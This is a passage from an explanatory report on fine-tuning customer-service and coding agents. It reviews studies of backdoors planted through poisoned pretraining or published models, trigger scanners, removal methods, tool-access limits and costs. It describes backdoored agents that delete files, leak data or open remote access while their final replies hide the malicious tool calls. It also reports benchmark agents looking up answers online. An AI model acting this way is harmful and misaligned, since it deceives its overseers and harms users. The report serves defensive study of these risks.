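The researchers argue that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success, which is fair if the attacker can keep trying. The single-attempt figures are better for comparison with studies that ran each test case once, and an agent that runs an attacker's program half the time is already dangerous. The results also varied a lot between random seeds. When one success in repeated attempts was enough to count, the middle model's rate ranged from 24% to 84%.

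The table covers a trigger made of ordinary text that already occurs in the victim's requests. With a rare string that the attacker had to place where the agent would read it, the largest model's rate was 10.5% by the generous count and 1.8% per attempt.

The paper's abstract reports the 92% alongside the finding that the attack still works when only 0.0005% of the text is poisoned, but the two results involve different triggers. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the researchers tested the largest model with only the rare string and one seed. The attack worked on 1.4% of requests by the generous count, and on 0.07% of attempts. With the same seed and trigger, it had worked on 20% of requests at 0.1% poisoning, so the drop to 1.4% was from 20%, not 92%.

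Training with 250 poisoned documents had no effect at any of the three sizes, although 250 had been enough for Souly and colleagues' backdoor, which made models output gibberish. Teaching a future agent to run a particular command seems to take far more poisoned text.

Clean training did almost nothing to remove the backdoor. With the ordinary trigger, the largest model produced the malicious command on 92.0% of requests after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning even raised the middle model's rate from 2.9% to 55.9%, because the raw model hadn't yet learned the format of a conversation with an agent. A developer could therefore test the raw model, find very little, fine-tune it on clean data and end up with a compromised agent. The shop starts from a chat model that already knows this kind of format, so the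 increase would probably be smaller, but the shop should still test the model before and after its own training.

Ability tests gave no warning either. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, and the clean one scored 58.3%.

Clean fine-tuning data therefore don't show that the base model is safe. Backdoors that Boisvert and colleagues planted at a later stage also survived clean fine-tuning. It's less clear how worried developers should be about large commercial models. The researchers expect them to be at least as vulnerable, because the attack worked better on larger models, but they tested only three sizes, up to 4 billion parameters, which is weak evidence. Poisoning 0.1% of a training set of 10 trillion tokens would take 10 billion tokens of text, which few attackers could get onto the web unnoticed. Nobody knows yet whether this kind of attack needs a fixed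 share of the training text or only a fixed amount.

### Compromised models for coding agents

An attacker who publishes a finished model can plant a backdoor much more easily than one who posts malicious text on the web, because they control all of the training. The Microsoft post by Minnich and colleagues covers this danger, and three of its authors also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a detailed set of experiments on coding models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. The researchers planted backdoors that made the models delete the user's files, leak the user's commands or open the computer to remote control.

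The attack needed a lot of poisoned data to work on code repositories unlike those in training. It never worked when there was one poisoned trajectory or fewer for every ten clean ones. It worked 33% to 63% of the time with one for every four, and 84% to 95% of the time with one for every two. In *Malice in Agentland*, poisoning 2.5% of the data was enough, but the test tasks closely resembled the training tasks. Someone who supplies a small part of the data would probably struggle to plant a backdoor that works everywhere, while the publisher of a model can poison as much of the data as they like.

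The poisoning also made the models worse at ordinary work, so Syros and colleagues added a short round of reinforcement learning on clean tasks. The backdoor remained intact, with success rates of up to 96.2%. They write that the training recovered most or all of the lost performance, but this overstates the larger model's recovery. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing real software bugs, that model scored 54.3% before poisoning, 47.4% after it and 47.3% after the reinforcement learning. The recovery appears only when runs that hit the time limit are excluded. The smaller model recovered most of its loss on this test, and on a command-line test it scored higher than before poisoning (35.6% against 31.0%).

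A developer should compare a downloaded model's scores with those of the original it was made from. A drop of seven points is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove tampering, since fine-tuning small coding models on clean data can lower scores by about five points. An improved score doesn't show that the model is safe either.

The shop also has to test the model in the set-up it will actually use. The two models' backdoors worked 97% and 91% of the time in the coding software that produced the training data, but only 37% and 63% of the time in a different company's software. The researchers also made versions that responded to the trigger only if the agent had access to one specific tool. The attack worked 63% and 95% of the time with the tool, and never without it. A security team that tests a model in a stripped-down environment could easily miss such a backdoor.

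When the agents misbehaved, their final replies mentioned only the user's task, but the malicious call appeared in the tool log and their written reasoning mentioned the trigger. Reading the reasoning would have exposed these backdoors, but checking the tool log is safer because the researchers cite other work in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked harmless.

Safe file formats and scanners for model files stop code that runs when the developer loads the file, but as *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out, they don't examine behaviour stored in the weights. A clean training history isn't enough either, because someone may have altered the file after training. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a backdoor made by editing fewer than ten neurons, though it also reports that advanced AI agents can spot such edits. The shop should download the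 model from its original developer and check the file against the published fingerprint, although a fingerprint, like the signatures on the shop's own data, reveals only changes made after it was created.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

A defender who has the weights can try to make the model reveal its own trigger. Microsoft researchers published a scanner for this, *The Trigger in the Haystack*, in February 2026. According to TechForge (2026), it works in four steps:

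1. Give the model only the markers that normally open a user's turn and let it continue. Compromised models often memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, so they may reproduce parts of them.
2. Look for pieces of text that keep recurring in the output.
3. Reconstruct possible triggers from these pieces.
4. Feed each candidate back in and look for an unusual internal pattern, in which the model processes the trigger almost separately from the text around it.

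The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that made them produce a fixed sentence, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. It did far better than the weight-based detector in *Malice in Agentland*, which flagged nearly every harmless task. But with only 13 clean models tested, the scanner's true false-positive rate could be as high as 21%, by the formula at the start of this section.

The false-positive rate matters most to someone who scans many models. If one public model in 1,000 has a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, about 50 of every 51 flagged models would be clean. This would be a serious nuisance for a public repository, but the shop is choosing between only a few base models and can pick another if one is flagged.

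Missed backdoors are a bigger worry for the shop. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the method was tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters, offers no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the first step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional series, rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and even that text wouldn't have activated it. The test didn't cover the full scanner, but it suggests that memorised text is a poor guide to triggers of this kind. The published results also concern what models write, so it isn't known how well the scanner works on an agent whose backdoor behaviour is a tool call.

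*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also set off the backdoors it studied. A search for a backdoor may therefore succeed without finding the exact trigger, unless the attacker has trained the model to ignore inputs that only resemble it.

Another approach is to monitor the model's internal activity for signs that it is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes simple classifiers that did this without knowing the trigger. Their AUROC was above 99%, meaning that they gave a random harmful case a higher score than a random harmless one more than 99% of the time. The false-positive rate is a separate measure that depends on where the developer sets the alarm threshold. The classifiers were tested on models built for the experiment, and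 may not work on a different model or on a backdoor designed to evade them.

Detecting a trigger doesn't necessarily help to stop the behaviour it activates. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers who knew the triggers found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Switching off many of these features rarely stopped the planted behaviour, which mostly depended on features elsewhere in the model.

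### Installing a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

Huang and colleagues tested a removal method that doesn't require finding the trigger. The hope is that a new backdoor will overwrite the old one, and that training the new one away will remove whatever is left. They tried this on Qwen3-8B in a simulated environment with email, files and a bank account. Each experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers plant a backdoor, playing the attacker. This is the one that the defender is supposed to know nothing about.
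2. Playing the defender, they plant another backdoor with a different trigger and a different action.
3. They train the agent on examples in which the defender's trigger appears but the agent behaves properly. Then they test whether the attacker's trigger still works.

They ran 115 such experiments up to the end of step two, with these results:

| State of the attacker's backdoor after step two | Experiments |
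|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Trigger still recognised, but original action gone | 19 |
| Partly working | 10 |
| Fully working | 15 |
| Unclear, because the defender's backdoor didn't take hold | 15 |

The paper's figure of about 56% erased excludes the last row, so it means 56 of 100 cases rather than 56 of 115. In 8 of the 19 cases in the second row, the attacker's trigger now mostly set off the defender's action.

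The paper introduces the method as installing a backdoor with a benign response, but in the experiments the defender's action wasn't always harmless. The actions for both backdoors came from the same list, which included transferring money and deleting files. A developer who copied the procedure could, for a while, have an agent that sends money when it sees either of two triggers. It would be safer to use a harmless action, such as writing a note, and to work in an isolated environment, but the experiments don't show whether a harmless action works equally well.

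Step three removed nearly all of the backdoors that had survived step two. The attacker's success rate ended below 5% in 35 of the 40 runs with detailed results. These runs disproportionately included cases in which the original backdoor had already stopped working, so that figure overstates the effect of step three alone. Step three worked better when the researchers trained the agent to carry on with the user's task (21 of 22 runs) than when they trained it to announce the trigger and refuse (14 of 18). Training the agent to carry on lowered its success rate on ordinary tasks by about 4 percentage points.

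The attacker's action never fully survived step two when both triggers were of the same type, such as two cities. This may be an artefact of the experiment rather than a useful rule. The researchers had trained the agent to write a set phrase whenever it recognised a trigger, and triggers of the same type shared a phrase. They think the shared phrase explains the result. A real attacker's backdoor is unlikely to share a phrase with the defender's, and the defender wouldn't know which type of trigger to choose anyway.

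Backdoors were harder to remove when one model contained several. When the researchers planted two to four together, step two erased only 28 of 78 (36%), but step three still left 19 of 21 below 5%. They also tested an easier case, in which the defender already knows one of the attacker's triggers and trains that one away directly. This removed 52 of the 60 other backdoors. One of the remaining backdoors, which sent money whenever the user wrote in French, still worked every time.

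The researchers examined an agent that no longer responded to its original trigger, using a method that estimates which words each layer of the model favours. Words connected with the trigger still ranked among the top candidates in the middle layers, although the final output was normal. This is only one illustrated example, but it suggests that the training taught the agent not to act on the trigger, rather than to forget it. It is unclear whether later training could bring the behaviour back.

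The results come from one small model, one simulated environment and backdoors that the researchers made themselves. Small changes in the attacker's method may also greatly affect whether a backdoor survives. The researchers took five backdoors that had survived step two and replanted them using trajectories from a different teacher model, and step two then erased four.

A more basic problem is that the shop couldn't tell whether the removal had worked. Huang and colleagues knew the attacker's trigger and could test it, while the shop would only see an agent that behaves well in ordinary conversations, as it did before the removal. If the shop has good reason to suspect a base model, it should switch to another. The removal procedure makes more sense as an extra precaution for a developer who can't switch.

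### Limiting what a compromised agent can do

Whatever the trigger, a compromised agent can do serious damage only through its tools, which the shop controls. For this reason, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* recommends checking actions before they run. Syros and colleagues recommend isolated environments and minimal access to tools. Neither team measured how much harm these limits would prevent, but the case for them is strong because they don't depend on anyone noticing the backdoor.

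**Permissions should be as narrow as the job allows.** Besides blocking lookups of other customers' orders, as suggested earlier, the tools' own code should send refunds only to the original payment method, once per order and never for more than the order's value. It should also cap the agent's total refunds per day. With a cap of €2,000, a backdoor that issues unjustified refunds can't cost more than that a day before someone has to look into it.

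**The agent's computer should connect only to approved addresses**, like the teacher's during recording. The chat is also an outgoing connection, because an attacker who poses as a customer can receive stolen data in the agent's reply. This is another reason to restrict what the lookup tool returns.

Coding agents are harder to restrict because they need to run commands. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* advises companies to check whether such agents inherit a developer's full credentials or run under a restricted account, and to control which files, commands, networks and passwords they can use. Running the agent on an isolated copy of the project with no real passwords in it would make most of the attacks in *Kerkoporta* much less damaging.

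**A person should approve actions that the shop can't undo**, such as a large refund to a customer who could withdraw the money immediately. The approval screen should show the order record and the exact tool call, taken directly from the database and the software around the agent. If it shows only the agent's explanation, a compromised agent could mislead the person approving the action. Requests also need to be fairly rare, because an employee who has to approve 300 refunds a day will soon stop reading them.

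**Logs should record every tool call with its arguments, and everything the agent read before it.** The shop should store the logs where the agent can't change them. The calls show what the agent did, and the earlier text may be the only way to identify the trigger. An automatic alert for unusual calls is more useful than a weekly review because it can shorten an attack.

Finally, the shop needs a way to roll back. It can restore a database from a backup and withdraw a false fraud report, but it can't recall an address that has already reached a stranger, so it should put most of its effort into preventing leaks. If the backdoor came from the base model, returning to last month's version of the agent won't remove it, because that version has it too. The shop therefore needs a fallback that doesn't share the same base model, such as an agent built on a different one or its own staff.

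## What curation, computing and validation cost, and when prompting is enough

Chowa and colleagues say that fine-tuning requires careful curation, extensive computing and rigorous validation, and contrast it with the "flexibility and safety" of prompting. For a job like the shop's, they are right about curation and validation, but the computing is surprisingly cheap.

The estimates below use published prices where possible. The wages, working times and typical conversation are illustrative assumptions, so readers with different numbers can recalculate the estimates.

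### Computing

At 15,000 tokens each, a little more than the average of 13,064 in Yuan and colleagues' data, the shop's 4,000 trajectories would total 60 million tokens. Three passes over the data, or one pass for each of the three random seeds in the recipe, would process 180 million tokens.

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that makes

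$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.8 \times 10^{8}) \approx 8.6 \times 10^{18}$$

operations. A GPU that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, which is realistic for an Nvidia H100, needs about 6 hours. Wyse, a site that tracks software prices, listed an H100 at the hosting company Together AI for $3.99 an hour in April 2026, so the training would cost about $24. The formula leaves out set-up time, failed runs and some extra work for long conversations, but even three times the cost would hardly matter.

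The shop can also pay a provider by the token to run the training on its own machines. Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing* lists training at $0.44 per million tokens for Qwen3-8B and $32 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest open models. The table shows how quickly the cost rises with a larger model or with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning row assumes 1,000 tasks, 16 attempts at each and three passes.

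| Training | Tokens | Qwen3-8B | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 180 million | $79 | $5,760 |
| Reinforcement learning | 720 million | $317 | $23,040 |

The second row is too low, because it leaves out the cost of generating the attempts and of the model that plays the customer.

Computing is the largest cost when a developer builds a general agent. Chang and colleagues trained their model on 512 H200 GPUs, making three passes over 44.5 billion tokens. The model uses 12 billion of its parameters for each token, so the same formula gives about 6,700 GPU-hours, or roughly $27,000 at the H100 price. The true cost was probably higher, since H200s are more expensive and models of this type rarely run as efficiently. The team then ran seven stages of reinforcement learning on 8 to 32 machines. They used public data and paid for no new human annotation, so they spent far less on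 curation than a developer who starts from nothing.

### Curation

If an employee spends five minutes reviewing each of the 4,000 trajectories, the review takes 333 hours. At $30 an hour, it costs $10,000, more than a hundred times as much as training the small model.

Writing the trajectories by hand would cost even more: $40,000 for 1,333 hours of work, at 20 minutes per trajectory. Nobody seems to have published a typical price for them, so the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

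A teacher model is much cheaper. In one conversation, the teacher might read 12,000 new tokens, reread 80,000 and write 3,000. Every step sends the whole conversation back to the model, which explains the rereading, but providers cache this text and charge less for it. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, gives the price of Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, as $8 per million tokens read, $0.40 per million from the cache and $40 per million written. At those prices, one conversation costs about 25 cents, plus perhaps 2 cents for a cheaper model that plays the customer. If the teacher completes 80% of its tasks, the shop needs 5,000 attempts to get 4,000 successes, which cost about $1,340.

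So checking the recordings is the expensive part. The shop could save most of that money by reading only the tool calls that an automatic screen flags. Reading the roughly 415 false alarms estimated earlier would take 35 hours and cost about $1,000. But the shop would then no longer review the recordings for bias and quality.

### A few careful examples or many automatic ones

The shop could also cut curation costs by using fewer examples. *LIMI* (2025) reported that 78 carefully chosen demonstrations produced a better agent than 10,000 ordinary training samples. Yuan and colleagues instead checked their 30,395 trajectories automatically. Checking them by hand, at five minutes each, would take more than 2,500 hours.

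The different starting models may explain the two results. *LIMI* started from a large model that already worked well as an agent, so a few demonstrations may have been enough to bring out skills it already had. Yuan and colleagues started from a 30-billion-parameter model that scored only 16.9% on MCP-Atlas, a test with many unfamiliar tools, and supervised training raised its score to 52.8%. A model that weak probably still has to learn the skills. Neither result shows how many examples a small model needs for one narrow job like the shop's.

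The choice also affects the three risks, though nobody appears to have compared the two approaches on any of them.

**Poisoning** is much easier to prevent in a small set. An expert can spend an hour on each of 78 examples for about $2,300, and the whole set is smaller than the 100 poisoned samples needed to compromise the shop agent in *Malice in Agentland*. Small sets can still be poisoned, though, since 20 to 50 examples were enough to plant a simpler backdoor in chat models. The safety of a large, automatically built set depends on what the checking program tests. For part of their data, Yuan and colleagues required the final records to match those of an earlier successful run. This would probably catch an extra refund, which changes the records, but not a call that only sends a customer's address to a stranger.

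Bias is easier to correct by hand in a small dataset but harder to measure. If only ten of the 78 examples involve ambiguous claims, five from each of two groups, changing one decision moves a group's escalation rate by 20 percentage points. A large dataset gives reliable rates, but if one teacher model wrote all of it, every conversation reflects that model's preferences.

The large set probably carries less risk of **overfitting**, provided it is varied. Yuan and colleagues' agents called 2,260 differently named tools, and 78 examples can't cover nearly that many. But 30,000 conversations with the same three tool names would teach the same shortcut as 4,000.

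As a compromise, the shop could sensibly start with about 200 conversations that someone has read closely. Three training runs would cost about $4. The shop can then add automatically checked data where the tests show a weakness, and stop when more data no longer helps.

### Validation

The best-known figures on the cost of testing agents come from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), who tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs for about $40,000, or $1.84 per run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on a selection of these benchmarks at roughly $800. Long software tasks cost more. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass over a benchmark of software problems with images costs more than $2,200 with the most expensive model it lists, and a developer may need dozens of passes.

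Published costs can be badly wrong. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found that the published cost of one 50-task run, $489.29, should have been $41.76 because of mistakes in accounting for cached text. A developer who budgets from a leaderboard should check how it handles this accounting.

The number of runs depends on how small a difference the developer wants to detect. To tell a success rate of $p_1$ from one of $p_2$, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each agent needs about

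$$n = \frac{7.84\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

runs. For 80% and 85%, this gives about 900 runs per agent. Most published tests are far smaller. Boisvert and colleagues tested their shop agents on 115 tasks, and at a success rate near 44% the standard error is 4.6 points. The true rate could easily be 9 points higher or lower.

The shop can save runs by giving both agents the same tasks, because some of the variation comes from the tasks themselves. If 10% of the tasks are solved only by the new agent and 5% only by the old one, about 460 tasks are enough to detect the 5-point difference. Running 115 tasks eight times can't replace running 900 different tasks, because repeats measure how consistent the agent is on those 115 but give little information about tasks the shop didn't think of.

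The tests for bias, interfaces and refusals then multiply the number of runs. The table shows a plausible plan for comparing the base model with one fine-tuned agent.

| Test | Calculation | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 900 tasks × 2 models | 1,800 |
| Renamed tools | 200 tasks × 2 sets of names × 2 models | 800 |
| New tools, changed rules and impossible tasks | 200 tasks × 3 tests × 2 models | 1,200 |
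| Bias | 200 pairs × 2 versions × 20 repeats × 2 models | 16,000 |
| Refusals | 200 pairs × 2 requests × 2 points in the session × 2 models | 1,600 |
| Total | | 21,400 |

Bias runs take up three quarters of the plan, mostly because each pair is run 20 times. The shop could cut the repeats to five and increase the number of pairs to 400, which would halve the bias runs and cover more kinds of customer.

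If the shop trains with three seeds and tests each result, the total rises to 42,800 runs. With a small model and simple tools, a run might cost 3 cents, mostly for the simulated customer, and the whole plan would cost about $1,280. For an agent that costs $1.84 per run, it would cost about $79,000. The review's "rigorous validation" can therefore be a minor expense or the project's largest, depending on what the agent does.

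*EarlyEval* can save money by predicting whether a run will succeed and stopping it early. This is reasonable for measuring success rates, and *EarlyEval* reports that it preserved them. The shop shouldn't use it for the safety tests, because an agent can leak data after the task's outcome is clear.

People also have to build the tests and read the results. Kapoor and colleagues report that setting up one benchmark could take a person-week before they built shared software for it. They also found problems that a success rate would not have revealed. When they used a model to inspect the logs, they found that some agents had looked up a benchmark's answers online and others had booked flights with the wrong credit card. They also discovered that one of their customer service agents had seen test data in advance, and had to discard its results after paying for the runs.

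### The shop's budget

The budget below assumes that the teacher records all 4,000 conversations and that the shop does five rounds of training, with three runs in each, to find good settings.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | 5,000 attempts by GPT-6.2 Astra | $1,340 |
| Reviewing the data | 333 hours at $30 | $10,000 |
| Training | 15 runs on Qwen3-8B | $400 |
| Building the simulated shop and tests | 80 hours at $75 | $6,000 |
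| Test runs | 42,800 at 3 cents | $1,280 |
| Reading test conversations | 300, at five minutes each | $750 |
| Total | | $19,770 |

Training accounts for 2% of the total cost and people's time for 85%. A developer who wants to save money will be tempted to cut the review, which is the main protection against poisoned and biased data.

### What prompting can replace

With prompting, the shop would leave the model's weights unchanged and put its rules, tool descriptions and perhaps a few examples in the prompt. Retrieval extends this by searching the shop's documents during the conversation and adding the relevant ones to the prompt. If the refund policy changes, an employee can edit a document without anyone having to retrain the model.

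Chowa and colleagues write that prompting generally can't match the depth of expertise that fine-tuning achieves. That may have been true of the models they reviewed, which include GPT-4 and several generations of Claude up to 3.7 Sonnet. Current models are much stronger, and there appears to be no 2026 study comparing a well-prompted frontier model with a fine-tuned small one on the same agent task.

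Most of the evidence for fine-tuning does not compare the tuned model with a current frontier model. After a further round of preference training, Yuan and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model beat a model from the same family with 16 times as many parameters on all three of their benchmarks, but that larger model is not a late-2026 frontier model. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) reports that customers trained models that beat frontier models on the customers' own tasks. This is plausible for some specialised work, but the company sells the training and would naturally choose successes to report. The post's only chart of tool use compares training methods on an older 7-billion-parameter model and includes no frontier model.

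The review's claim that prompting offers safety is only partly right. Prompting avoids the risks that come from changing the weights, but others remain.

| Risk | What prompting avoids | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Learning the tool names in 4,000 recordings | A prompt adjusted until it passes the shop's own tests, and tool habits from the provider's training |
| Bias | Learning the staff's 60:40 split from the recordings | The base model's own bias, skewed examples in the prompt, and the effect of temperature |
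| Poisoning | Malicious examples in the shop's training data | A backdoor in the base model, and malicious instructions in text the agent reads |
| Weakened refusals | The damage that harmless training data can do | Harmful requests that the base model already accepts |

MoFo, a law firm, recommends that companies consider retrieval instead of fine-tuning, citing Cisco research that found fine-tuned models more vulnerable to prompt injection. The advice is sensible, but retrieval gives an attacker another place to put instructions if outsiders can edit the documents. Retrieval can also reintroduce the staff's bias. If the agent looks up similar past claims before deciding whether to escalate a new one, it will retrieve more escalations for group A.

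A prompted agent therefore needs nearly the same tests, and the shop has to repeat them. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without notice and keep its name, so the agent's behaviour could change even if the shop changes nothing.

### Who still offers fine-tuning

The shop may not be able to fine-tune the model it wants. OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to organisations that hadn't used it before on May 7, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. The remaining active customers can start new training jobs only until January 6, 2027. Their fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models. OpenAI has already retired fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

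Fine-tuned OpenAI models also cost more to run. At the rates in OpenAI's *Pricing*, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini costs twice as much as the ordinary one, and training it on 180 million tokens would cost $900.

Tessl, a software company that wrote about OpenAI's decision, reports that companies can still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. The shop should check which model versions each service covers before planning to use one. Open models are the safer choice. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* offers supervised and reinforcement learning for Qwen, GLM and Kimi models, and Thinking Machines Lab offers a similar range of models.

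Hosting companies retire open models too. Thinking Machines Lab retired more than a dozen on June 12, 2026, including Llama-3.1-8B, which several of the studies described earlier used. But anyone can download an open model's weights and run them elsewhere, so if the shop keeps a copy of the base model and its LoRA add-on, it can decide for itself when to retrain.

### When fine-tuning pays for itself

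Prompting costs more per conversation if it needs a larger model. The table estimates the cost of the typical conversation assumed earlier for four OpenAI models, with prices per million tokens. *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026) gives the cache price for Sol, OpenAI's mid-priced model. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) gives the prices for Luna, the cheapest, but no cache price, so the Luna estimate assumes no cache discount.

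| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | One conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.40 | $40 | 24.8 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 | $0.40 | $20 | 14.0 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | 6.2 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | | $0.50 | at most 1.1 cents |

Together AI's *Pricing* lists dedicated hosting for a fine-tuned model as a separate charge from training, billed by the minute. At $3.99 an hour, one H100 running all month costs about $2,900, even if few customers write in.

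The number of conversations the shop needs to recover its investment is

$$N = \frac{C}{c_p - c_f}$$

where $C$ is the extra one-off cost of fine-tuning, $c_p$ is the cost of a conversation with the prompted model and $c_f$ is the cost with the fine-tuned one. The shop would have to build and run most of the tests for a prompted agent too, so $C$ is about $12,000 rather than the full $19,770.

If the shop handles 100,000 conversations a month, hosting costs 2.9 cents per conversation and fine-tuning saves 3.3 cents per conversation compared with GPT-6.2 Sol. The shop then breaks even after about 364,000 conversations, or nearly four months.

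It also has to retrain when its tools change or when it moves to a better base model. Each retraining, with 1,000 new conversations and a new round of tests, costs about $5,000. Doing this twice a year adds 0.8 cents to the cost of every conversation and moves the break-even point to nearly five months.

The result depends heavily on volume. At 50,000 conversations a month, hosting alone costs 5.8 cents per conversation, and with retraining the fine-tuned agent never pays for itself. Compared with GPT-6 Luna, it doesn't pay for itself even at 100,000 a month, provided that Luna can do the job. Price cuts for prompted models can also erase the savings. At the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, the shop would have broken even in about a month, before counting retraining. A developer who fine-tunes to save money is assuming that prompted models won't soon become much cheaper, but recently they have.

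All of this assumes that both agents are equally good. If the agent fails and an employee spends ten minutes fixing the problem, the failure costs $5. One percentage point of success is then worth 5 cents per conversation on average, more than the whole saving from fine-tuning. With $q_f$ and $q_p$ for the two success rates and $h$ for the cost of a failure, the formula becomes

$$N = \frac{C}{c_p - c_f + h\,(q_f - q_p)}$$

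If the fine-tuned agent succeeds two percentage points more often, the shop breaks even after about 90,000 conversations, before counting retraining, but it never breaks even if the agent succeeds one point less often. Distinguishing an 80% success rate from an 81% one takes about 25,000 runs per agent. The runs would be affordable at a few cents each, but the shop would struggle to write that many different realistic tasks.

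So the shop should build its tests first and try a prompted model on them. If that model performs well enough, fine-tuning is unlikely to be worth the trouble at ordinary volumes. If it falls well short, the shop can use the same tests to find out whether fine-tuning helps, and a first attempt with 200 carefully read conversations costs very little.
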